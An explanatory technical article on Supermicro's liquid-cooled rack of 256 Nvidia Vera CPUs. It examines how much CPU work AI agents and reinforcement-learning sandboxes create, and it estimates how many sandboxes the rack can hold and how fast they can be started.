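# Supermicro's liquid-cooled rack of 256 Nvidia Vera CPUs for AI agents

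## What the rack is and why agents need CPUs

The Supermicro NVIDIA Vera CPU Rack is a cabinet of servers for running the programs that AI agents use. It holds 256 Vera processors, which are central processing units (CPUs) designed by Nvidia. It has no graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that Nvidia is better known for and that train and run most large AI models. Supermicro, a server manufacturer in San Jose, California, announced the rack on October 22, 2026, as a companion to the GPU racks it already sells.

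An agent is an AI model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, other software carries the action out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Each requested action is a tool call, which may involve running a program, querying a database or fetching a web page, and most such work runs on CPUs. Since nobody can be sure beforehand what a model's code will do, operators usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code and tools cannot affect anything outside it.

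*Supermicro Introduces the NVIDIA Vera CPU Rack* (Supermicro, 2026) presents the machine as a way to give agents a dedicated supply of such sandboxes. The German text of the release, published by Hartware as *Supermicro präsentiert flüssigkeitsgekühltes NVIDIA Vera CPU-Rack mit 256 CPUs für Agentic AI* (2026), lists 22,528 cores, 45,056 threads and up to 22,500 sandboxes running at once, or about one per core. A core is an independent processing unit of a CPU, and a thread is one of the instruction streams that a core can run at the same time. Each Vera has 88 cores with two threads per core, which gives these totals for 256 CPUs. The entire rack is liquid-cooled. Supermicro has offered it "on request" since the announcement, which in practice means through its sales staff.

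### One agent step through the hardware

In *NVIDIA Vera CPU Sets a New Standard for Agentic Workloads in AI Factories*, Nvidia explains how the GPU and CPU divide the work, using the example of a model whose task is to compile and run hello.c, a short C source file.

The step begins on the GPU. A prompt, which may come from a user or from the result of the previous step, starts the model generating tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The model first generates a statement that it will compile and run the file, then the tool call, `gcc -o hello hello.c ; ./hello`, which runs on a CPU. The first half of this command uses gcc, a compiler, to translate the source code into instructions the processor can execute and save them in a file called hello. The second half runs that file, which prints "Hello, world!" and ends with the return code 0, the conventional signal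 of success. This output goes back to the GPU as new input, and the model generates its next tokens, which in Nvidia's example are a comment that the program seems to have worked.

GPUs are poorly suited to running an agent's tools, such as compilers. A GPU is fast because it performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which is what a language model requires. A compiler works through its input in order and keeps branching according to what it finds, so it benefits much more from one fast core than from thousands of parallel arithmetic units. Nvidia therefore argues for CPUs with many cores that are each fast, because sequential execution delays every step of an agent's work. For example, a hypothetical agent that makes 60 tool calls of two seconds each waits two minutes for CPUs, however fast the GPU is.

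Nvidia is therefore right that the CPU is on a single agent's critical path, the chain of steps that determines how long the whole task takes. Nvidia also argues that slow CPUs leave expensive GPUs idle, but this depends more on the operator, because a GPU that serves many agents can generate text for one while another's command runs. The only way to know how much GPU time is lost is to measure it on a given workload.

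Server CPUs use two main instruction sets, which define the basic operations a processor can carry out. Intel and AMD chips use x86, while Vera uses Arm; heise online's *Nvidia attacks AMD and Intel with ARM server processor Vera* specifies version 9.2. A program compiled for one instruction set does not run natively on the other, which matters to anyone moving existing software to the rack. The file hello.c is unaffected because the sandbox compiles it on the spot and gcc produces Arm instructions. An agent that depends on a ready-made x86 program needs either an Arm version or emulation software that translates the instructions as they run, which usually slows the program.

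### Live agents and reinforcement learning

A coding assistant working for a customer repeats this loop until the task is finished. The output of each tool call goes into the next prompt, and the model itself does not change.

Developers run the same loop in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks many times and GPUs update its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, according to how well each attempt scored. The result of a tool call then also serves as evidence for the score. If the model in Nvidia's example were learning to write hello.c, the correct output with a return code of 0 could count as a success and a compiler error as a failure. Each attempt needs a clean sandbox, because files left over from one attempt might help or hinder another. Nvidia says on its product page for the rack that thousands to millions of environments run in parallel,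 and that operators often assign each one its own CPU core.

The two uses load a CPU differently. A live agent's sandbox is idle while the model generates text, so operators can oversubscribe a machine, placing more sandboxes on it than it has cores because they expect most to be idle at any moment. If too many become busy at once, tail latency (the delay for the slowest few per cent of requests) rises. In a live service, this affects the users who made those requests. In training, it can delay the whole run, because a run that waits for every attempt in a batch before updating the model can go only as fast as the slowest sandbox.

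GPU racks already contain some CPUs, but managing the GPUs takes up part of those CPUs' time. Supermicro pairs its new CPU rack with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 (NVL72 from here on), a GPU rack that trains and runs the models. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in each NVL72, and a separate account in Tom's Hardware describes trays that each carry two Vera CPUs and four GPUs. In *NVIDIA Unveils Vera, the CPU for Agents*, Nvidia (2026) calls Vera the "host CPU" of such systems, meaning the processor that manages the GPUs and supplies them with data. The 36 CPUs have 3,168 cores in total. The 256-CPU rack has about seven times as many cores, and none of them have to manage GPUs.

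Nvidia's plan for a large installation reflects this split. In a post introducing the Vera Rubin POD, a group of 40 racks designed to work as one system, Nvidia lists five types of rack and a total of 1,152 GPUs, the number in 16 NVL72 racks. The other four types provide faster text generation, storage for the models' working context, networking, and CPU capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, the CPU racks handle reinforcement learning and orchestration, the work of starting, scheduling and connecting all these jobs.

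Supermicro also proposes using the rack on its own, without GPUs, for databases, data analysis, large software builds and cluster management with schedulers such as Slurm and Kubernetes.

### What Nvidia designed and what Supermicro adds

Most of the numbers in Supermicro's announcement come from Nvidia, which designed the processor and, in outline, the rack. *NVIDIA Launches Vera CPU, Purpose-Built for Agentic AI* (Nvidia, 2026) introduced a 256-CPU liquid-cooled rack based on MGX, Nvidia's modular reference architecture, from which manufacturers build their own systems. Nvidia said 80 companies supported MGX. Supermicro's rack and the NVL72 both use the third generation of the design, so a data center can give them the same kind of power and cooling connections.

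Nvidia also supplies the rack's networking, which includes Spectrum-X Ethernet and the BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a network card with its own processor, which handles traffic and security separately from the main CPU. This separation matters for agents because Nvidia's monitoring software can run on the DPU and observe a sandbox from outside the machine running the sandbox.

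Supermicro turns the design into a working installation. It removes the heat with DLC-2, its second generation of direct liquid cooling, in which liquid flows through metal plates fixed to the chips. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps the coolant through the racks and passes its heat to the building's water. Customers can power the rack with a conventional alternating-current supply or with a neighboring power rack that delivers 800 volts of direct current and can hold backup batteries.

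The rest is largely service. According to Hartware, a single Supermicro team surveys the site, plans the installation, integrates and tests the equipment, installs it and supports it afterwards. The team tests both complete racks (level L11) and clusters of racks (level L12). Supermicro sells the whole package as Data Center Building Block Solutions, or DCBBS. In an earlier description of the rack, *Supermicro's 100% Liquid-Cooled NVIDIA Vera CPU Rack*, Supermicro says it has used the same framework to build sites with more than 100,000 GPUs. That is evidence of experience with liquid cooling at scale, though not with this rack.

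Any manufacturer that builds Nvidia's full design will have the same 22,528 cores, so the core count gives buyers no reason to prefer Supermicro to a competitor, though price, delivery, cooling and support may. Supermicro advertises speeds up to 1.8 times those of leading x86 CPUs on some agent workloads, but Nvidia publishes the same figure for the chip, so Supermicro's claim isn't evidence of a second measurement.

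### From the March design to the October product

Nvidia launched the Vera chip and the 256-CPU rack design on March 16, 2026, at its GTC conference in San Jose. It said the chip was in full production and partners would have it in the second half of the year. Nvidia listed Supermicro as a manufacturer, but Supermicro did not yet present such a rack of its own. In *Supermicro Reveals DCBBS*, released the same day, Supermicro (2026) previewed two GPU systems, a storage platform and a small server with two Vera CPUs and room for six GPUs.

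On May 31, at an event in Taipei, Nvidia narrowed the date to "starting this fall" and described two main forms of the CPU-only product: dense liquid-cooled racks and air-cooled servers with two processors. By late July, Supermicro had posted a description of its own 256-CPU rack online, with nearly all the specifications it would announce in October. The October announcement mainly added the offer to sell the rack. Nvidia in March and Supermicro in the summer both wrote of "more than 22,500" concurrent environments, but Supermicro's October release says "up to 22,500", although the hardware had not changed.

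A similar product followed within a month, and buyers could easily confuse the two. On November 16, Nvidia announced a rack of 192 Vera CPUs for scientific computing in *NVIDIA Expands Vera CPU Platform to Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. Supermicro will sell this rack too. It has eight CPUs in each tray and connects them with InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, while the 256-CPU rack uses Ethernet. In its summer description, Supermicro had recommended the larger rack for scientific simulation as well as for agents, but customers who mainly run simulations now have a rack designed for them.

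### Specifications and gaps

The most detailed specifications come from Nvidia's product page and describe the rack design in general. Nvidia calls them preliminary and subject to change, and gives them all as "up to" values, so the table below shows maximums rather than the contents of any particular order. In the table, rack height is measured in units (U) of 1.75 inches, so 48U is about 2.1 meters of mounting space. Cache is a small, fast store of data on the processor. Memory bandwidth is how fast processors can read and write their main memory. Thermal design power (TDP) is the sustained heat, in watts, that a chip's cooling must remove.

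| Specification (preliminary maxima) | One Vera CPU | Full rack |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 1 | 256 |
| Cores / threads | 88 / 176 | 22,528 / 45,056 |
| Level 2 cache | 2 MB per core | 2 MB per core |
| Level 3 cache | 164 MB | 42 GB |
| Memory | 1.5 TB | 400 TB (200 TB recommended) |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | 300 TB/s |
| Network slots | – | 64, with BlueField-4 support |
| TDP | 250 to 450 W, configurable | No figure |
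| Height | – | 48U |
| Cooling | Air or liquid | 100% liquid |

Most figures in the rack column are sums over separate servers. A program can normally use only the memory of the server it runs on, and software that needs more has to spread its work across the network. This suits sandboxes, which are small and independent of one another, but a single very large database could not simply use the rack as one computer with 400 TB of memory.

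Nvidia has evidently rounded that memory figure up, since 256 CPUs with 1.5 TB each would have 384 TB. The configuration it recommends has only half the maximum, or about 0.8 TB per CPU. The page also lists 64 network slots, one for every four CPUs, but has the placeholder "gen Xx" where it should specify which generation of the PCIe connection standard they use. A buyer would be wise to get the memory and networking configuration in writing.

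The October release, as published in Hartware, still does not give the amount of memory or the number of DPUs that Supermicro installs. It also omits the price and the power draw of the whole rack, and says only that the product is available, without giving a delivery time. Supermicro says that the 800-volt option lowers both capital and operating costs, but does not say by how much. ServerNews' *Supermicro представила стойку с 256 процессорами NVIDIA Vera на жидкостном охлаждении* (2026), an independent report published two days after the announcement, covers the same power options, security functions and standalone uses, and also gives no price or power figure.

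Supermicro also names no customers. Nvidia has published lists of AI laboratories and cloud companies adopting or considering Vera, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Oracle. Those lists cover the processor in all its forms, so they are not evidence that anyone has ordered this rack from Supermicro.

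## Measuring how much CPU work agents create

How useful the rack's 22,528 cores are to a buyer depends on how much of the agents' work runs on CPUs. Two agents that each take a minute per task can load a server very differently, because one may spend the minute compiling code while the other mostly waits for web pages. An operator considering the rack therefore needs records of real tasks that show how long each tool call ran, how many cores it kept busy and how much memory its sandbox held. Tests of how those times change with faster cores, more cores or several agents sharing the same cores would also help.

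Comparable records are hard to collect because a model given the same task twice may choose different commands, so runs on two machines can differ for reasons unrelated to the hardware. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by recording a model's replies once, along with the time each took, and replaying them in later runs. The tools still ran each time, but the replies and their timing stayed the same, so any difference in speed came from the machine. An operator can do the same with its own agents on a rented server.

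### The CPU's share of a task

Choi and colleagues, of Korea University and Microsoft Research Asia, tested three kinds of agent on a machine with 24 virtual CPUs, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the remote model. Retrieval agents answered questions by searching an index of Wikipedia passages stored on the machine. Web-search agents looked for answers online. Coding agents wrote and repaired programs, and their tasks included SWE-bench, a benchmark of fixing reported problems in software repositories.

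When each task ran alone, tools on the local machine took up 62% of the total time in retrieval, 39% in coding and 10.5% in web search. The web-search tasks took up to seven times as long as the retrieval tasks, but about half of that time was spent waiting for outside web services. More CPU cores would not shorten that wait, so a task's length does not reliably indicate how much CPU it needs.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of applications, ten in all. In five of them, tools and other components outside the language model took the largest share of the time or nearly did. These shares don't quite measure CPU work, however. In an automated research agent, running experiments took 90% of the time, but the experiments used containers with GPUs, which Supermicro's CPU rack does not have. An operator should separately measure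 the time a tool spends computing on a CPU, computing on a GPU and waiting.

The share also varies within a single application. Chang and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, on six categories of request. The model took up to 90% of the time in some categories, while tools took up to 84% in others.

### What a faster CPU can save

Take a task that lasts 100 seconds, of which 40 are CPU work and 60 are the model generating text. A CPU that is 1.5 times as fast finishes its part in 26.7 seconds. The model still needs 60, so the task now takes 86.7 seconds, about 13% less than before. In general, if CPU work makes up a fraction f of the task and the new CPU is s times as fast, the saving as a fraction of the original time is:

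f × (1 − 1/s)

This is a form of Amdahl's law, a standard result in computer science about speeding up one part of a system. Nvidia cites the law in its case for fast CPUs, but the law also limits how much Nvidia's own CPU can speed up an agent.

The table below applies the formula to the shares that Choi and colleagues measured. The speedup of 1.5 is the maximum Nvidia gave in March for sandboxes compared with x86 processors, and 1.8 is the maximum in Supermicro's announcement.

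| Type of agent | Local tools' share of task time | Time saved if the CPU is 1.5 times as fast | Time saved if it is 1.8 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 62% | 21% | 28% |
| Coding | 39% | 13% | 17% |
| Web search | 10.5% | 3.5% | 4.7% |

The share in the second column is the most time that any CPU, however fast, could save. The formula can also be used to find how fast the CPU must be to reach a given overall speedup. To run 1.5 times as fast, the 100-second task would have to finish in 66.7 seconds. That leaves 6.7 seconds for the CPU work, so the CPU would have to be six times as fast. A seller who presents a chip's speedup as an agent's speedup is leaving out the time the model takes.

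Faster GPUs raise the CPU's share of task time. If a new GPU halves the model's time in the example to 30 seconds, CPU work makes up 57% of a 70-second task. The CPU that saved 13% of the original task's time still saves 13.3 seconds, but that is now 19% of the shorter task. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research that found the bottleneck shifting toward the CPU in systems with powerful GPUs.

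Operators can also reduce the CPU's share of a task's time by having each GPU handle several requests at once. They group requests this way to get more text out of each GPU. When Chang and colleagues had a GPU generate text for up to four requests at a time instead of one, the time per token rose from 7 to 30 milliseconds. The agent in this test operated a desktop computer, and its bottleneck shifted from the desktop sandbox to the model.

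The fraction f must be measured on a machine as busy as the real one will be. Choi and colleagues sent one retrieval request every two seconds and raised the number of cores from two to eight, which cut the average time per request by a factor of 13. Four times as many cores cannot do the work itself 13 times as fast, so most of the gain probably came from requests no longer having to wait their turn. An operator who measures tasks only one at a time will miss that waiting and underestimate how much extra capacity would help an overloaded server.

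### Idle stretches, bursts and memory

When Choi and colleagues ran tasks one at a time, a retrieval task used about 86% of one core on average, a coding task 22% and a web-search task 14%. Demand during a tool call was often much higher. One retrieval benchmark peaked near two cores because its agent made about two searches at once. In SWE-bench, CPU demand varied between requests, with a standard deviation of 1.57 cores, because each repository has its own tests to run.

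These bursts can overlap when tasks share a machine. Each SWE-bench task left the CPU idle most of the time, but when the researchers raised the arrival rate to two tasks per second, CPU use peaked at the machine's full capacity. At six per second, tasks took 2.4 times as long as at one every two seconds.

Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (2026) describes a similar pattern found by Yang and colleagues at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin, who combined production data with experiments on open-source agents. CPU use stayed low for long periods, then rose sharply when tools ran. One experimental workload made 580 model calls and 552 tool calls, passing work between the GPU and the CPU hundreds of times. Both processors had spare capacity on average, but either could briefly delay the whole task.

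Yang and colleagues propose a server design, Agora, that lends idle cores to other jobs while protecting agents from delays when their tools need the CPU. According to Network World, Agora raised CPU use by about 30%. The design helps only operators who have other suitable work to run on the same machines.

Live services also have to wait for people. Chang and colleagues examined 35,037 sessions from one day of a deployed coding agent's records. In the median session, the model and tools were active for 20% of the time, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. If CPU work made up 40% of the active time, such a session would use the CPU for 8% of its duration. This is why operators oversubscribe their CPUs, though the safe limit depends on memory as well as cores.

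An idle sandbox uses almost no CPU time, but it may still hold memory to keep the agent's files and programs as the agent left them. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, the median sandbox peaked at about 0.8 GB of memory, and the highest peak, during compilation and testing, was 28 GB. Choi and colleagues found far smaller peaks in their coding tasks, from 9 to 156 MB. Their retrieval agents needed about 98 GB, but nearly all of that was a single index that every request shared. Because memory use varies this much, a buyer cannot safely estimate memory per sandbox from someone else's workload.

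Reserving enough capacity for the worst case is expensive. In the production system behind *VenusRL* (2026), a reinforcement learning platform, sandboxes used only about 8% of a server's memory on average but accounted for more than 60% of non-GPU costs. It is therefore useful to measure average use, peak use and how often several sandboxes peak together.

A slow sandbox may also be waiting for storage. Choi and colleagues found that tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming problems, took 6.4 times as long at the highest request rate as at the lowest. Even at the lowest rate, the disk was writing about 200 MB per second, close to its limit of 207. An operator who recorded only task times might have bought a faster CPU, which would have done little for this workload.

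### Core speed and core count

Nvidia and AMD disagree about what agents need most from CPUs, and each sells chips that fit its argument. In an interview reported in *Nvidia and CoreWeave rethink agentic AI infrastructure* (Gayton, 2026), Nvidia's Hannah Coutand recommended "fast, beefy cores" with high memory bandwidth. AMD's *Agentic AI isn't one workload, it's an end-to-end workflow* says that CPUs that manage GPUs often benefit from fast cores, but that agents' own work calls for more cores than the 16 or 32 per chip that many companies buy by habit.

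Adiletta and colleagues at Brown University provide evidence from outside the industry. They recorded a Qwen3 model working on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. They kept the 39 of 47 tasks that finished without a model error and replayed them on an Intel Core i9-14900KS, a desktop chip with eight fast cores and 16 slower ones, letting the agents use only the fast cores. They used simulated delays in place of the GPU and subtracted them from the results, so their speedups cover only the CPU's part of a task.

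Raising the core frequency from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz gave a median speedup of 1.154x for one agent and 1.341x for eight agents running at once. The first figure may be slightly low, since the paper's medians for one agent using one thread per core, 12.05 and 10.28 seconds, give a ratio of 1.17. Adding cores helped a single agent even less, with a gain of at most 5% from one core to four and a change in the median of less than 1% from four to eight.

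The effect on a whole task is smaller still. If CPU work takes 40% of the task's time, a CPU speedup of 1.154 shortens the task by about 5%, and a speedup of 1.341 shortens it by about 10%.

Raising the frequency from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz would have made the CPU's part 2.2 times as fast if all of it had depended on core speed. Applying Amdahl's law to the single-agent result suggests that only about a quarter of it did. Adiletta and colleagues found little sign that slow memory explained the rest. Doubling main memory speed changed the median by about 1%. Quadrupling the frequency of the "uncore", the part of the chip that contains the shared cache and the connections between cores, gained about 5% at most.

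The most likely explanation for most of the remainder is time spent waiting. The researchers counted everything except the simulated GPU delays as CPU time. That would include slow writes to disk and downloads, and a higher clock speed does not make downloads faster. In one coding run that Chang and colleagues traced, the slowest command was a "pip install", which typically downloads a software package before installing it. It took 171 times as long as the quickest command, a small text edit.

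The slowest tasks sped up more than the typical ones. For one agent using one thread per core, the time within which 95% of tasks finished fell from 109 to 82 seconds, a speedup of 1.33, and the number of tasks that took more than 100 seconds fell from four to one. There were only 39 tasks, so this result depends on a few of them. Speeding up the slowest tasks matters for training because the slowest attempts can hold up all the others.

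With eight agents on eight cores, the median task took 20% longer than with one agent on one core. The eight agents shared the cache and the path to memory, and the software that serves the model ran on the same eight cores. The uncore mattered more than with one agent. Raising its frequency from 1 to 3 GHz improved performance by 10% to 18%, depending on how many threads each core ran. Most of the benefit of faster cores came between 2.5 and 4.5 GHz, and the last step to 5.5 GHz added almost nothing.

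These results apply only partly to servers. Adiletta and colleagues note that Intel's related server chips have a maximum frequency of 4.2 GHz with 8 cores and 3.9 GHz with 64. Server buyers therefore choose from a narrower range of speeds and a much wider range of core counts. A separate CPU rack doesn't have to run the software that serves the model, which removes one source of contention, but each of its chips may run dozens of sandboxes, which adds others. Vera also has its own core design, caches and memory system. The desktop study is a good reason to test core speed separately from core count, but its results can't be used to predict the result on Vera.

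Core count matters more for heavy jobs. Chang and colleagues chose ten Terminal-Bench tasks that run compute-heavy code and gave each sandbox between 8 and 96 cores. With more cores, the sandbox finished its work faster and the bottleneck shifted toward the model. This is consistent with the desktop result, because large builds can often compile many files in parallel, while an agent that edits a file, runs a short test and reads the error has little work to divide among cores.

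More cores also help when many agents compete for them. With SWE-bench requests arriving every two seconds, Choi and colleagues found that going from two cores to eight made tasks 1.88 times as fast. Web search tasks became only 1.04 times as fast. When they slowed the model's replies to a third of their normal speed, the SWE-bench speedup fell to 1.09 times, because slower replies spread out the tool calls and fewer ran at once. An operator who switches to a faster model may therefore need more cores for the same number of agents.

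For a single agent with little work to run in parallel, Nvidia's case for fast cores is the stronger one, although the benefit is modest. When a fleet of agents keeps every core busy, total output depends on the number of cores multiplied by the speed of each under full load.

How an operator divides CPU cores among sandboxes can matter as much as a new chip. Chang and colleagues ran the same software installation in eight sandboxes on 128 CPUs. It took an average of 54 seconds when each sandbox had 16 CPUs to itself, and 66 seconds, or 22% longer, when all eight shared the pool. Adiletta and colleagues also found that separate cores performed better than a shared pool. But with fixed allocations, a sandbox that suddenly needs more cores cannot use those of an idle one, so the better choice depends on how uneven the work is.

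Scheduling rules need the same care. Choi and colleagues limited the number of simultaneous tool calls to the number of cores and queued the rest. Retrieval tasks finished 3.23 times as fast on average, but coding tasks took 2.76 times as long. In another test, they divided six cores among three kinds of agent according to need, giving three to retrieval, two to coding and one to web search instead of two to each. They applied the queueing rule only to retrieval. Average task time fell by 32%, although web-search tasks took 28% longer. This is a larger improvement than a CPU 1.8 times as fast gives any type of agent in the table above, and it required no new hardware.

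### Slow sandboxes and idle GPUs

In reinforcement learning, slow sandboxes can waste GPU time, which usually costs far more than CPU time. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a framework for training agents to use tools, limits this waste by overlapping many attempts, much as a live service overlaps the work of many agents.

Overlapping has limits, because a paused attempt still occupies part of the GPU system. In the systems that *VenusRL* aims to improve, a paused attempt keeps its generation slot, one of a limited number available. It may also keep its cache of intermediate results, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again at the next step. Chang and colleagues found that this cache could take up to 11 GB of GPU memory for a single Claude Code session. The operator can discard the cache to free memory, but the GPU then has to repeat the work. When tools take longer,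 the system has to hold more paused attempts.

Even GPUs that have been kept busy may run out of work near the end of a batch. *Heddle* (2026), which describes a system for managing such attempts, reports that the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median. If a run waits for every attempt, its GPUs fall idle one after another until the slowest finishes.

Suppose the median attempt in a batch takes 5 minutes, the slowest takes 20, and 40% of the slowest attempt is CPU work. A CPU 1.5 times as fast would end the batch 2 minutes and 40 seconds sooner, which would free 3.2 GPU-hours per batch on the 72 GPUs of one NVL72. The gain is smaller if the slowest attempt is slow because the model wrote an unusually long answer. In the coding example in *Heddle*, both text generation and tool times varied widely, so operators need to find out which one delays their own batches.

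Some training programs, such as those built on the open-source framework *Orchard* (2026), start generating the next round of attempts while still updating the model from the current one. This keeps the GPUs busy, but according to Nvidia, when a CPU finishes evaluating an attempt too late to influence the next update, the text generated for that attempt is wasted and the model learns more slowly. GPU use can stay high even when this happens, so operators should count late and discarded attempts as well as idle time.

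Part of the delay comes from the software that manages the sandboxes. An attempt in *Orchard* requires dozens of commands, at 0.28 seconds each. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service that Amazon built for its own training, isolates the overhead by timing commands that do nothing. The median command took 2.0 milliseconds on Amazon's service, 14.3 on the open-source agent-sandbox and 203.5 on OpenSandbox, which is also open-source. At those rates, 50 commands add 0.1 seconds of overhead on Amazon's service and about 10 seconds on OpenSandbox.

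Starting sandboxes takes time too. Amazon's service delivered 10,000 of them in 308 seconds, while a tuned version of agent-sandbox needed 547 seconds. Both figures are Amazon's own, but the difference is large enough that anyone comparing two CPUs should run the same sandbox software on both.

No standard ratio of CPU cores to GPUs can replace these measurements. *SwarmX* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests scheduling software for agents on production clusters with nearly 1,000 GPUs and more than a million CPU cores. The GPUs and the CPU cores run separate services, so the ratio of over 1,000 cores per GPU doesn't show how much CPU work agents create. The service on the CPU cores converts video files from one format to another, uses no GPUs and is, in the researchers' words, "not AI-native". The researchers also tried their software on CPU-heavy tools for agents and report consistent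 gains, but they leave out the figures for lack of space.

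## Working out how many sandboxes one rack can hold

The announcement's figure of 22,500 sandboxes is the rack's core count, 22,528 (256 CPUs × 88 cores), rounded down. This matches the one core per sandbox that Nvidia describes as common in training, so the figure fits a workload in which every sandbox keeps about one core busy all the time. A sandbox needs far less than one core if its agent spends most of its time waiting for a model, but it can use 16 cores when compiling a large program.

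Nvidia could have counted threads instead, which would have given 45,056. Operators can choose whether each core runs one thread or two while the system is running. Two threads share the core's resources, so a sandbox with one thread will usually run more slowly than a sandbox with a whole core.

Rounding down to 22,500 leaves 28 spare cores, about one for every nine CPUs. That isn't enough to run the operating systems and the software that starts and stops sandboxes. The BlueField-4 cards handle networking and security tasks, but some of the work stays on the Vera chips. An operator who reserves two cores per CPU for that work has 22,016 left for sandboxes, a loss of about 2%.

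Neither Nvidia nor Supermicro describes a test behind the figure, and nobody else appears to have published a test of a full rack. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* reports Nvidia's statement that the environments run independently at full performance, and calls this very impressive "if the system can achieve that in real-world workloads". The available tests are of much smaller systems. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia's Vera CPU for the data center* is about a standalone chip. EconoTimes' *Modal's Vera Benchmark Leaves Live Agent Performance Untested* (2026) describes how Modal, a company that rents out sandboxes, internally compared a Vera machine with an Intel one. Tests of one machine can't show what happens when all the servers in a rack use the same network, storage and scheduling software at once.

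Nvidia also claims that the rack has more than four times the sandbox capacity of an x86 server rack, which would mean the x86 rack holds at most about 5,600 sandboxes. If Nvidia counted one sandbox per core on both racks, the claim is only a comparison of core counts.

### The CPU limit and the memory limit

Two limits determine how many sandboxes fit, and the capacity is whichever is smaller:

CPU limit = cores × target utilization / share of time active

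Memory limit = total memory / memory per sandbox

The share of time active is the fraction of a sandbox's life during which it uses a core. If it uses several cores at once, the time on each core is added together, so using four cores for 10% of the time counts as 40%. Target utilization is how busy the operator is willing to keep the cores on average.

Nvidia's recommended 200 TB of memory would give each of 22,500 sandboxes about 8.9 GB. The chips support up to 384 TB, which would give each sandbox about 17 GB. The table shows three hypothetical workloads at 200 TB.

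| Workload | Memory per sandbox | CPU limit | Memory limit | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always active, 100% utilization | 8 GB | 22,528 | 25,000 | 22,528 |
| Always active, 100% utilization | 16 GB | 22,528 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Active 10% of the time, 70% utilization | 2 GB | about 157,700 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Only the first workload matches the advertised number. In the second, memory runs out when 45% of the cores still have no sandbox, so a buyer would have paid for cores they can't use. Ordering 384 TB of memory would raise the memory limit to 24,000 sandboxes, and the cores would again be the constraint. In the third workload, which resembles a live service, the rack holds more than four times the advertised number. More memory would raise that to about 157,700, where the cores run out.

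With 200 TB of memory and 70% utilization, the memory and core limits are equal when each sandbox uses 12.7 GB multiplied by the share of time it is active. For sandboxes that are active 10% of the time, that is about 1.3 GB. If they use more, memory is the limit. This threshold falls as agents become less active, so a buyer with less active agents should worry more about memory than about cores.

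In measured workloads, the number of sandboxes that fit depends heavily on how much the operator reserves for each one. The coding tasks that Choi and colleagues ran used 22% of one core on average, so at 70% utilization the rack's CPUs could support about 71,700 sandboxes. The median sandbox that Chang and colleagues measured peaked at 0.8 GB of memory, so the rack could hold 250,000 of that size. But their largest peaked at 28 GB, and an operator who reserved that much for every sandbox could fit only about 7,100. Reserving less is safe only if the large peaks are rare and don't coincide. Both studies used other machines, so these figures illustrate the method and do not predict the rack's capacity.

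### Fitting sandboxes into separate servers

The formulas treat the rack as one pool, but each sandbox must fit inside one server. Nvidia describes trays one unit high with up to four servers each. Even if such trays filled all 48 units of the rack, they would hold only 192 servers, so some servers must have two CPUs. If all do, the rack has 128 servers, each with 176 cores and, in the recommended configuration, about 1.56 TB of memory.

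Such a server has room for 97 sandboxes of 16 GB, with some memory left over. The whole rack therefore holds 12,416, slightly fewer than the 12,500 in the table. The operating system and the files it caches also use some of the memory.

Data that sandboxes share can matter more. The retrieval agents in Choi and colleagues' tests all used one search index of about 98 GB. Each server needs only one copy, but copies on 128 servers would take up 12.5 TB, or 6% of the rack's recommended memory. An operator could keep the index on fewer servers, but sandboxes on the remaining servers would then have to query it over the network.

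### Leaving cores free for bursts

An operator who oversubscribes the cores has to leave some idle on average, because the number of active sandboxes keeps changing. Suppose that one 88-core CPU holds 616 sandboxes, and each needs one core 10% of the time, independently of the others. On average, about 62 are active and use 70% of the cores. By the binomial distribution, demand exceeds 88 cores less than 0.1% of the time. If the operator raises the number of sandboxes to 792, average use rises to 90% of the cores, and demand exceeds supply about 14% of the time.

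This calculation is optimistic because real sandboxes often become active together, as in the bursts described in the previous section. A training run may start thousands of attempts at the same moment. The 70% figure is a starting point that an operator can adjust after watching real demand. For training environments that are always active, oversubscription only slows the attempts down.

### How fast sandboxes have to start

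Keeping the rack full is harder than filling it once, because new sandboxes have to replace those that end. The number of starts needed per second is the number of live sandboxes divided by their average lifetime in seconds. If 22,500 sandboxes each last five minutes, the rack needs 75 starts a second. With the same lifetime, the 100,000 sandboxes in the third workload would need about 333.

Managed services already reach rates of this order. In *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, Royal and Hockin (2026) report a rate of 300 sandboxes a second per cluster, with 90% ready within 200 milliseconds, for Google's sandbox service for Kubernetes, the widely used software for running programs across a cluster. The service does this with a warm pool, a supply of sandboxes started in advance. The technique suits the rack, but waiting sandboxes also take up memory, so the pool reduces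 the number of sandboxes that can do useful work.

Spikes in demand can be harder to handle than average rates suggest. Latent Space, a publication on AI engineering, reports that the largest customer of Daytona, another sandbox company, runs about 850,000 sandboxes a day, or about 10 a second on average. But reinforcement learning, which makes up roughly half of Daytona's usage, can push demand from nothing to 100,000 CPUs at once. Daytona can start 50,000 sandboxes in about 75 seconds, or about 667 a second.

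Weld and Adams of Modal report in *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds* that the company's new system started a million sandboxes in under a minute. The table shows how long each service, including the Amazon service from the previous section, would take to fill an empty rack at its published rate.

| Service | Starts per second | Time to start 22,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 32.5 | 11.5 minutes |
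| Google | 300 | 75 seconds |
| Daytona | 667 | 34 seconds |
| Modal | over 16,000 | under 1.4 seconds |

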